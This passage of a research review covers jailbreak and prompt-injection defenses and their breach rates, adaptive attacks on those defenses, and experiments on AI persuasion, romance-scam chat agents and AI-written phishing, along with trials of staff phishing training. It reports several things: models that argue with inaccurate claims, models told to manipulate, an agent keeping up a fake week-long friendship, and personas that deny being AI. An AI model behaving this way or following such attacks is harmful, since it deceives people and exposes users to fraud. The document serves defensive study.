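The new architecture uses far less computation. Most of the drop in refusals from the original 0.38% did not come from it, because the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Still, one refusal in 2,000 exchanges is very few, and some of those refusals were presumably justified.

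The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker than it looks in the table. The final version's rate is based on a single high-risk jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. If this version were no better than the one before it, testers would expect about 1.7 such jailbreaks in that many attempts, and would find one or none 48% of the time. At the 2025 design's rate, they would expect 3.7 and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The final version is therefore probably stronger than the 2025 design, but the test gives little evidence that it is stronger than its immediate predecessor. These percentages are also approximate, because they treat attempts as independent, while testers build on whatever worked last time.

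Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. The paid testers had not found one for the preceding version either, but experts working outside the bounty program did, with considerable effort and automated tools. At least one person has also claimed a breach in public use. SecurityWeek reports that a researcher said he had beaten the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a later model, and that Anthropic disputed this, saying that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public.

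These classifiers cover a narrow subject. Developers can describe in advance what a dangerous answer about nerve agents contains, and very few ordinary users need one. Whether a request to forward mail or pay an invoice is harmful depends on who made it rather than on its content, which is the same difficulty people face with phishing.

### Attackers who study the defense

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the team's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

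The difference came from how the attackers worked. Earlier evaluations had often replayed a fixed set of old attacks or used general-purpose attack programs that were not tailored to the defense. Nasr and colleagues chose a method to suit each defense, watched how the model responded and kept revising their attacks. Two defenses against prompt injection had let through as few as 1% of the old attacks, but they let through more than 95% of the revised ones. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who together succeeded in every scenario they tried.

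Some of the defenses trained the model on known attacks. This is a sensible way to stop those attacks, but it may leave the model unprepared for new ones, just as a course built around last month's phishing emails may leave people unprepared for different ones.

*The Attacker Moves Second* is a severe test by design. It gave attackers large amounts of computing power and tested whether a defense could fail, not how much effort a real criminal would need. It also tested each defense alone, while a company can layer several. The success rates come from different benchmarks, so readers can't use them to rank the defenses.

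Anthropic's classifier tests instead measured how much work a breach takes, so both results can be true. A defense that takes a skilled attacker 30 hours to break is useful against an impulsive teenager and much less useful against a government. Thirty hours may also be little work for an attacker who needs to extract a secret only once.

### Why prompt injection may never go away

In December 2025, David C compared prompt injection with SQL injection to explain why he doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and is now rare. The remedy was the parameterized query, in which a program sends the command and the user's data separately, so the database treats whatever a visitor types as data.

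Developers can train an LLM to give priority to its instructions, or mark which passages come from outside, but the model's design does not enforce the distinction between instructions and outside text.

He recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but an LLM will remain open to such tricks, so he advises designers to limit the damage with conventional software that the model can't override. One simple rule is that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then summarize it but could not send the user's files anywhere, because the stranger has no right to send them.

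This protects the user even when the attack on the model fully succeeds. It also makes the assistant much less useful, since people want an assistant that can read a message and act on it. David C says that if the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit an LLM.

The figures Anthropic has published since then mostly support what he said. They come from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and test results. According to VentureBeat's summary of the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, none of 200 prompt injection attempts worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the breach rate was 78.6% without them and 57.1% with them.

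If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would get through about 90% of the time within 12 tries and almost always within 200. The actual figure of 78.6% suggests that the chance varied widely, with attempts succeeding quickly for some attacks or tasks and hardly ever for others. Developers can use this information to find the tasks where attacks succeed quickly, which are where the agent's powers most need limiting.

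Newer models do better on some tests. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8. The zero for Opus 4.6, an older model, probably reflects easier attacks. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 improved most in its resistance to prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browsing.

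Progress is uneven, however. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best score yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. Because one score can improve while another gets worse, a company choosing an agent needs the score for the kind of work it plans to give it.

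### What model developers can do that employers cannot

An AI developer can run the same attack 200 times on identical copies of a model, and earlier attempts don't affect later ones. An employer who sends the same phishing email to one person 200 times learns very little after the first few, because the person remembers the email and may warn colleagues. Anthropic has also kept thousands of exchanges from past jailbreak attempts, and it can replay them against each new classifier to check whether an old vulnerability has returned.

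The developer also controls the repair. When testers got around the 2025 classifiers, Anthropic could build a replacement and deploy it to every user without their having to install anything. A fix is therefore easier to deploy for a hosted AI model than for ordinary software, which runs on millions of machines that belong to other people. Developers who publish their models for download give up that advantage because they cannot recall the copies.

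AI developers are good at three of the six steps of software repair: reproducing a failure, distributing a change and checking afterward whether it holds. They are much worse at writing a fix that will stop the next attack as well as the last one. An employer trying to protect staff has the same trouble with the fix and lacks most of the developers' other advantages. This supports the claim that people's weaknesses are repaired less reliably than models' are, but it gives no reason to think that a model is harder to fool than a person. The published rates are bad for an agent with broad powers facing a persistent attacker.

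Control of the model also does not extend to everything around it. Assistants reach mail, files and other systems through connecting software, much of it built on an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and that many companies now use. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in such software. The firm said that fixes had been released for the five flaws it had made public, but not yet for many of those it had reported privately. Those will have to go through the same slow process of disclosure and patching as any other software flaw.

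## Experiments: how strongly AI can influence people

Measuring AI's influence on people takes many participants, and since 2025 researchers have recruited tens of thousands for experiments on political opinion. In typed conversation, chatbots changed opinions more than skilled human persuaders did, although most of the change faded within months. The experiments on scams and phishing are mostly much smaller. They show that AI can deceive people cheaply, but they give less reason to think that it does so better than a competent human.

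### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments appeared in *Science* in December 2025. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested 19 LLMs on 76,977 UK adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The effects are averages, so a 10-point effect could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and nobody else moved.

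Conversation persuaded people more than reading did. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

The researchers also varied the models, their training and their instructions.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
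|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply for its predicted persuasiveness (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

On this trend, a model would need more than 100 times the computing power to gain as much persuasiveness as GPT-4o did between two versions of apparently equal size. Personalization, which many people feared after the Cambridge Analytica affair, added little.

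The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This made a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o, though it helped the most advanced models much less. A developer's control over its hosted models would not stop someone from downloading a small model and making it more persuasive this way.

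Chatbots that made more factual claims tended to be more persuasive. Across the eight strategies researchers tried, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Chatbots told to appeal to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than those simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

Many of the claims were inaccurate, and accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Hackenburg and colleagues had an LLM check 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated persuasive effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who were initially opposed.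 About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it persuaded people no better. But that instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test.

These results make persuasion harder to distinguish from manipulation, because the most effective chatbots argued from evidence, and much of that evidence was wrong. A listener persuaded by it might well have returned to their original view after checking it.

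### AI against expert persuaders

A second project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 participants had 18,978 typed conversations, most of them on ten UK policy issues. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

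| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, once the researchers allowed for chance, none of the 275 people in the first two studies did better than the average AI. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on which group of persuaders the person belonged to.

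The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could practice against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length worked better. It had been replying in under a second with messages of about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters (an estimated difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way), and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

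This suggests that a developer could add friction to the model instead of the person, by capping the length and speed of a hosted model's replies about politics. But the AI would still be as persuasive as a coached champion, and people who wanted a quick, detailed answer would find it worse. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it is unclear whether capping only one would be enough.

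Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The vigilance that Mercier describes would help little here, because few people know enough about a policy issue to check 37 claims in 14 minutes.

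The final experiment measured donations of real money, because a rating on a screen costs participants nothing. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The canvassers had to type every message, so this experiment can't show whether they would raise more than the AI if they spoke to people in person.

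In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies a second time, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

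### Manipulative tactics and their results

Emotional pressure may matter less than expected if a chatbot persuades mainly by making many claims. Akbulut and colleagues measured the two separately in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence participants' views on public policy, or their choice between two invented investment funds or two invented health supplements.

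The model had one of two sets of instructions, both with the same hidden goal. The first told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. The second told it not to deceive anyone. Another LLM then searched the policy conversations for eight such tactics. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies under the first set of instructions and in 8.8% under the second.

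On the policy task, more than tripling the number of manipulative replies made no detectable difference to what participants believed or did. On the investment task, instructions to manipulate were more effective at strengthening views that people already leaned toward, but no more effective at reversing their views or getting them to invest money. On the health task, the instructions reversed more people's preferences. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model produces manipulative replies does not reliably predict how often manipulation succeeds.

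One possible reason is that some of the tactics backfire. Conversations in which the model appealed to guilt or fear were less likely to change people's minds, while those in which it disparaged another group or made participants doubt their surroundings were more likely to. These are only correlations, though. A model may appeal to guilt when a person is already resisting, and the resistance would then explain both the tactic and its failure.

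A filter that counted manipulative phrases would therefore catch attempts at manipulation, which may be worth stopping in themselves, but it would be poor at finding the conversations that change people's decisions. It would also need testing in more than one setting, because the AI had its largest effects on investment and its smallest on health, and results in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US. The health effect may have been small partly because the comparison group was given unusually persuasive information cards.

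### A week with an artificial friend

Romance-baiting scams influence people more slowly. A scammer befriends or courts someone by text for weeks, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in this business, mostly in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them victims of human trafficking, and 30 held other roles, such as team leader, smuggler or money launderer. They also interviewed five people who had been scammed.

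The interviews describe scams run in stages. Junior workers send opening messages, often pretending to have the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor or skeptical. They then use scripts to build trust with the rest and hand each victim over to a senior specialist, who takes the money. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies from the chat history. None described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. The main obstacle was that forced labor still cost less than the models. When the interviews ended in 2025, AI had not yet made conversation in the long middle stage of this scam cheap enough to change Herley's arithmetic.

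To find out whether an LLM could do the junior workers' job, Gressel and colleagues told volunteers that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days. One was a university staff member with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent added typing errors and delays, broke long messages into short ones, kept summaries of earlier days and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. Both partners used tactics from real scam playbooks but kept the relationship platonic.

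On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of volunteers and the human partners with 18%. Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One volunteer called its company "almost addictive". Some had suspected that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its explanations, such as an apology for being forgetful when it forgot someone's name.

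Only 22 people finished the study, so the percentages represent ten people and four people. If the two partners had been equally likely to succeed, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance 3% to 18% of the time, depending on how many volunteers complied with both. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity tool, which some people may have found more useful. The human partners were also university employees doing this as part of their job, not experienced criminals. The experiment is good evidence that an LLM can keep up a false friendship for a week, but weak evidence that it does so better than a real scammer.

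Gressel and colleagues also tested two protections. They asked three models playing a human persona whether they were AI, in five different ways and 20 times each. None admitted it, but all three models are now old. They then ran three moderation tools on 250 scam conversations, each covering seven days. They had GPT-4.1 write these because sending real victims' messages to outside companies would have been unethical.

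| Conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI moderation tool | Google Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting scams | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers judged every flag on a romance-baiting conversation to be a mistake, so they put the true detection rate at 0.0%. OpenAI's tool, for example, flagged an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The rate is a little unfair to two of the tools, which look for abusive language and also missed every other scam. Llama Guard's result matters more because it caught most of the cruder scams. The romance-baiting conversations contained little for it to detect, since they stopped before anyone asked for money and consisted of messages a real friend might send. A tool that judges one message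 at a time can't catch this kind of scam until late, if at all. Gressel and colleagues recommend looking instead for patterns across a whole conversation, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments.

### Phishing messages written by AI

Phishing takes much less time than romance baiting, so researchers can test it on more people. An early trial, *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024), compared emails written by GPT-4 with emails that people had designed to exploit readers' mental shortcuts. According to the summary in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), up to 44% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails and up to 79% on the human-designed ones.

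A later trial found no such gap. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searched online for information about each target and then wrote a personal email. Its emails had a click rate of 54%, the same as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a control group's emails. When a person helped the AI, the rate was 56%. The trial divided 101 people among four groups, so it could have missed a fairly large difference between AI and experts.

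*Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Brigham Young University, compared text messages written by GPT-4 and by students. The 25 participants supplied details about their jobs, hobbies and social media posts. Each later received 12 printed messages based on those details, six by GPT-4 and six by students, who had some instruction in phishing and about 15 minutes to write up to four messages. Participants ranked the messages and marked the point in the ranking above which they would click. The researchers did not tell them at first that the messages were phishing.

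Participants said they would click on 28.0% of GPT-4's messages and 21.3% of the students'. The uncertainty range for this 6.7-point difference runs from a 2.9-point advantage for the students to a 16.3-point advantage for GPT-4. The Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) said that AI "often exceeded" humans in deceptiveness, but the journal version of the paper, from August 2026, does not establish either that AI was better or that the two were equal. The study also did not record actual clicks, and its human writers were novices.

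The topic made a clearer difference. Participants said they would click on 38% of messages about their jobs, 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about social media posts. The email about the vacation policy is a job-related lure. When asked which messages came from AI, participants did no better than chance, so advice to watch for AI-sounding text would not have helped them.

The best evidence from real inboxes comes from a German university, where Czybik and colleagues sent phishing emails to 7,741 staff. The click rate was 10.0% for emails that AI had personalized and about 4% for generic ones. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of personalization, because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information online. Among staff who had such information, the click rate for generic emails was roughly 6%. The researchers had warned everyone that a phishing exercise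 was coming, which probably lowered the rates. They had also arranged for the emails to bypass the spam filter, so more of them arrived.

A phishing researcher wrote 99 of the delivered emails by hand and got a click rate of 24.2%, much higher than the AI's. But each email took seven minutes to write, or about half an hour of skilled work per click. The AI's emails cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. An attacker targeting a particular executive might still hire the expert, but the AI would be the better choice if a password from any employee would do.

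### How much of this survives outside the laboratory

Most participants in the persuasion experiments were paid volunteers who had agreed to give the task their attention. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges with the model, and Gressel and colleagues asked for at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. Outside an experiment, people can ignore a chatbot, and many will. Hackenburg and colleagues say in their *Science* paper that the conditions that make AI most persuasive may be the hardest to reproduce in ordinary life. Mercier makes a similar argument, that attention is the main limit on persuasion.

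If 5% of voters each had one conversation like those in the 2026 experiments and moved by 12.9 points, average opinion would move by roughly 0.65 points. After some months, 1.9 points per person would remain, and the average shift would be about 0.1 points. To get the larger shift, a campaign would have to hold its conversations shortly before the vote or repeat them, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

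Attitudes also predict behavior imperfectly. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on opinions and on actions were uncorrelated, and in which information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to act. The phishing results also fit the skeptics' case. The click rate for personalized AI emails was 54% in a trial with 101 people and 10% in one with thousands of employees. The models, emails and recipients all differed, so the laboratory setting may explain only part of the drop.

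Some of these objections have good answers. The effects were still detectable up to ten months later, which should not have happened if participants had only been telling researchers what they wanted to hear. In the donation experiment, people gave up real money, though never more than £1. Salvi and others found in a shopping experiment that AI could influence purchases. The AI's advantage over human persuaders held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. As for attention, hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and campaigns have reportedly begun using AI to exchange text messages with voters.

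The fading of persuasive effects matters less for fraud than for politics. A political campaign's influence has to last until people vote, but a scammer's only has to last until the victim hands over a password or money.

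## Field trials: does security-awareness training work?

Most large organizations train their staff to recognize phishing, partly because regulators and insurers expect it. The largest workplace trials suggest that the usual training prevents few clicks on phishing links, if any. Employees are more useful for reporting phishing emails, because one report can protect everyone else who received the same email.

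### Annual courses and embedded training

An annual course is usually a set of videos and quizzes that every employee must complete. Embedded training instead puts the lesson on the page that opens when someone clicks a simulated phishing link, on the theory that people learn best from a mistake they have just made. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) describes embedded training as a multibillion-dollar industry.

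Early research was favorable. In *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies*, Baki and Verma (2021) reviewed 82 papers and pooled results from the 37 that reported enough data. They concluded that training significantly improves people's ability to detect phishing.

Much of that research took place in laboratories, often with university students. The participants had volunteered and knew they were there to judge emails or websites. In one study they spent 15 minutes on the training. An employee with a full inbox has less time and isn't looking for phishing. Researchers also often tested participants soon after the training, but Ho and colleagues cite work in which quiz scores returned to their starting level within four or five months, and in one case within a month.

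### Why a falling click rate proves little

Employers often judge a program by whether fewer people click on simulated phishing emails as the year goes on, but the click rate also depends heavily on which lures they send. In the trial by Ho and colleagues, the failure rate ranged from 1.8% for a warning about an Outlook password to 30.8% for an email about a changed vacation policy. An email about enrolling for benefits fooled 7.6%. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the enrollment email in June would see its failure rate fall by 23 percentage points even if nobody had learned anything.

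A control group, which receives the same lures but no training, separates the effect of training from differences between lures. Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023) sent three simulated phishing emails to staff at an Israeli financial institution with about 5,000 employees. Failure rates fell over time, but Ho and colleagues point out that the study had no true control group, so weaker lures may explain the drop.

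Random assignment also matters, as does keeping track of everyone afterward. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends a diagram used in medical research to show how many people a study assigned, trained, followed up and analyzed. With it, readers could see, for example, whether a company had dropped a whole department from the results.

### The hospital trial

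Ho and colleagues ran their trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical center, between January and October 2023. In each of eight months, 19,789 employees received one simulated phishing email, drawn from a set of ten. The hospital had randomly divided them into five groups of roughly 3,950. When employees clicked, those in the control group saw an ordinary "page not found" error, those in one training group saw a page of general tips, and those in another got an interactive exercise with questions about a sample email. The other two groups got versions of the tips and the exercise adapted to the email they had clicked on.

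The table compares the control group with the average of the four training groups.

| Lure | Control group: clicked | Training groups: clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Benefits enrollment | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Shared document | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Medical file on OneDrive | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Docusign request | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
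| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Training lowered the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, from a base of about 14%. The benefit is probably real. After adjusting for the lure, the month and each person's earlier clicks, Ho and colleagues found that the odds of clicking (the chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking) were 9.5% lower in the training groups, with a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points. But the benefit was small compared with the differences between lures, and training made almost no difference to the failure rate for the most successful lure.

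The 1.7 points is an average over everyone in the training groups, including people who never clicked and so never saw a lesson. The effect on those who did see one was presumably larger. But reaching only the people who click is a weakness of embedded training itself. A typical campaign in the trial fooled about 10% of its recipients, so the other 90% got no lesson from it. Avoiding one lure was also little guarantee of avoiding the next, and hundreds of employees got past the first seven emails and clicked on the eighth.

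The control group's error page may also have made some people suspicious, which would make training look slightly less effective than it was. The trial covered a single organization. It counted clicks, and some people who click a link would still stop before typing a password.

The hospital's staff also had to take an annual course, which they completed at different times of year. Ho and colleagues found that people who had taken it recently were no less likely to click. Each additional 30 days since the course was associated with 0.2% lower odds of clicking, whereas a fading benefit would have raised the odds. The difference is tiny and could be due to chance. Because everyone had to take the course, there was no untrained group for comparison, and a benefit that never faded would also have left click rates flat over time. But earlier studies found that knowledge fades within months, so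 the course more likely had little benefit to begin with.

### Ten seconds of training

The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the lessons. More than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds. Depending on the format, between 37% and 51% of sessions lasted zero seconds, although software that blocks scripts may account for some of these. People completed only 24% of sessions. The completion rate was about the same the first time (23%) as later (24%), so people don't seem to have tired of the lessons.

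Employees who had completed an interactive exercise later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who had been offered one and hadn't completed it. This doesn't show that requiring everyone to finish the exercise would help, because employees decided for themselves whether to finish, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

Ho and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this self-selection is the whole explanation. If finishers were simply more careful, they should have done better whatever the format, but people who finished a page of tips did no better than people who closed it. This argument is reasonable, but finishing a page of tips takes less effort than finishing the interactive exercise, which required an answer to every question. People completed 33% of the sessions with general tips and only 16% of those with the general interactive exercise, so those who finished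 the exercise may have been a more careful minority.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups doesn't settle whether finishing the interactive exercise reduces clicking. Averaged over the ten lures, the interactive groups and the groups that saw tips both clicked about 12% of the time. But staff completed only about one interactive session in five, so even if finishing did cut clicks by 19%, the group average would barely have changed. A better test would require a randomly chosen half of the staff to finish the exercise.

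### Harm, or only a reminder

An earlier trial found that embedded training made employees slightly more susceptible to phishing. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a large company whose businesses include logistics, finance and transport. Over 15 months, 14,733 employees each received eight simulated phishing emails. Only half of them would see a training page if they entered a password or ran a malicious attachment.

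Employees in the half with training clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 in the half without it. They also entered passwords or ran attachments 27% more often. As a share of emails sent, the difference in clicks was a little under one percentage point, about half the size of the benefit at the hospital. The company had been running embedded training before the trial began, so the trial compared continuing the training with stopping it.

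A false sense of security may explain the result. Of the questionnaire respondents who remembered the training page, 43% agreed that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it, so this evidence is weak.

In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of being reminded that phishing exists. They sent three simulated emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. After a failure, some employees saw the usual training page at once and others got a link to it the next morning. A third group got no lesson, but an email copied to their manager warned them that another failure would mean compulsory training. The control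 group got no message after a failure. The table covers people who had failed at least once.

| Response to a failure | People | Entered a password twice | Entered a password all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page at once | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Training the next morning | 146 | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Warning email, no lesson | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

All three responses worked better than no response. The warning email was about as good as the training page at stopping people from entering passwords again, and better at stopping them from clicking. The groups were small (the 7.9% in the control group is ten people, and the 0.7% is one), but the results suggest that the training page's content added little.

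Interviews with 25 employees support the same conclusion. Almost all of those who had seen the training page had not read it, because they lacked time or closed it once they realized the email was a test. Some who fell for all three emails could recite the rules for spotting phishing. Their problem seems to have been inattention, which is hard to correct with a list of tips. Compulsory training after a second failure made no detectable difference, and neither did offering a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email.

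If training works mainly as a reminder, its effect should wear off. Lain and colleagues suggest this is why training helped when the emails were a few weeks apart but not when they were spread over 15 months. A reminder might also make people more suspicious of everything, but none of these trials recorded whether trained employees ignored more genuine mail.

### Compulsory courses and harder lures

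A defender of training could fairly object that a trial is a poor test of a lesson if nobody reads the lesson. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested compulsory courses at an American financial technology company. Some employees watched lecture videos and took a quiz, while others also worked through interactive exercises with sample phishing emails. The company tracked completion and, within the next three months, sent each of 12,511 people one simulated phishing email.

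The failure rate was 10.6% after the lectures, 10.4% after the lectures and exercises, and 9.8% in the control group. None of the differences was statistically significant. However, the control group had only 462 members, because the company needed most of its staff to complete the training for legal reasons. The true effect of training could therefore plausibly be anything from a benefit of about 2 percentage points to a harm of about 3.5, a range that includes the 1.7-point benefit at the hospital. The two courses can be compared more precisely, since each had about 6,000 participants. Adding the exercises probably didn't cut the failure rate by much more than one point, which weakens the case that interactive training is the answer.

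Rozema and Davis also rated the difficulty of their emails with the NIST Phish Scale. On this scale, an email is harder to detect if it has fewer cues that could give it away, such as misspellings or a suspicious link, and if its story fits the recipient's work better. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones.

The researchers call this the first large-scale validation of the scale, but their ratings do not follow it closely. The emails they list as easy had 13 to 17 cues, and those they list as hard had 14 to 18. They also rated two vague notices about security vulnerabilities as hard, although both had many cues and a poor fit. The company's security staff could evidently tell which emails would work, but it is less clear that the scale predicts this.

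A measure like this is still necessary, since a company that wants to report a 2% failure rate can get close to it by sending easy emails. LLM-written phishing creates a further problem, because it may contain few of the mistakes that the scale counts. In *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026), three experts discuss how to measure a program's effectiveness, among other questions.

### Why the same people keep clicking

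Some employees repeatedly fail phishing tests. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid et al., 2026) analyzed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a university ran between 2016 and 2020, with 19,341 faculty and staff. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not.

This gap could exist because people differ in lasting ways, such as their skills or the kind of mail they get at work, or because clicking and then seeing a training page changes what a person does next. If the differences are lasting, an employer can use a list of repeat clickers to identify people who need better technical protection. If each click makes the next one more likely, preventing one also makes later ones less likely.

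Hydari and colleagues used statistical models to separate the effect of a click from lasting differences between people. When they adjusted for those differences, a click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 percentage points. When they also adjusted for the fact that earlier behavior determines who sees a training page, the estimate was 7.1 points. They treat these figures as lower and upper limits. They say lasting differences may explain 85% to 90% of the apparent effect, but this range is based on the lower limit. At the upper limit, lasting differences would explain only about 40%.

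Even 40% is substantial, and it helps show that employees differ in how susceptible they are, which can't be seen from overall click totals. It therefore makes sense to give some of them extra protection.

At the university, a click and a lesson together made people more likely to click again, but this does not contradict the hospital trial. Everyone who clicked at the university saw a training page, so it is impossible to tell from the data what would have happened without one. Clicking may make people more likely to click again, and the lesson may undo part of that effect.

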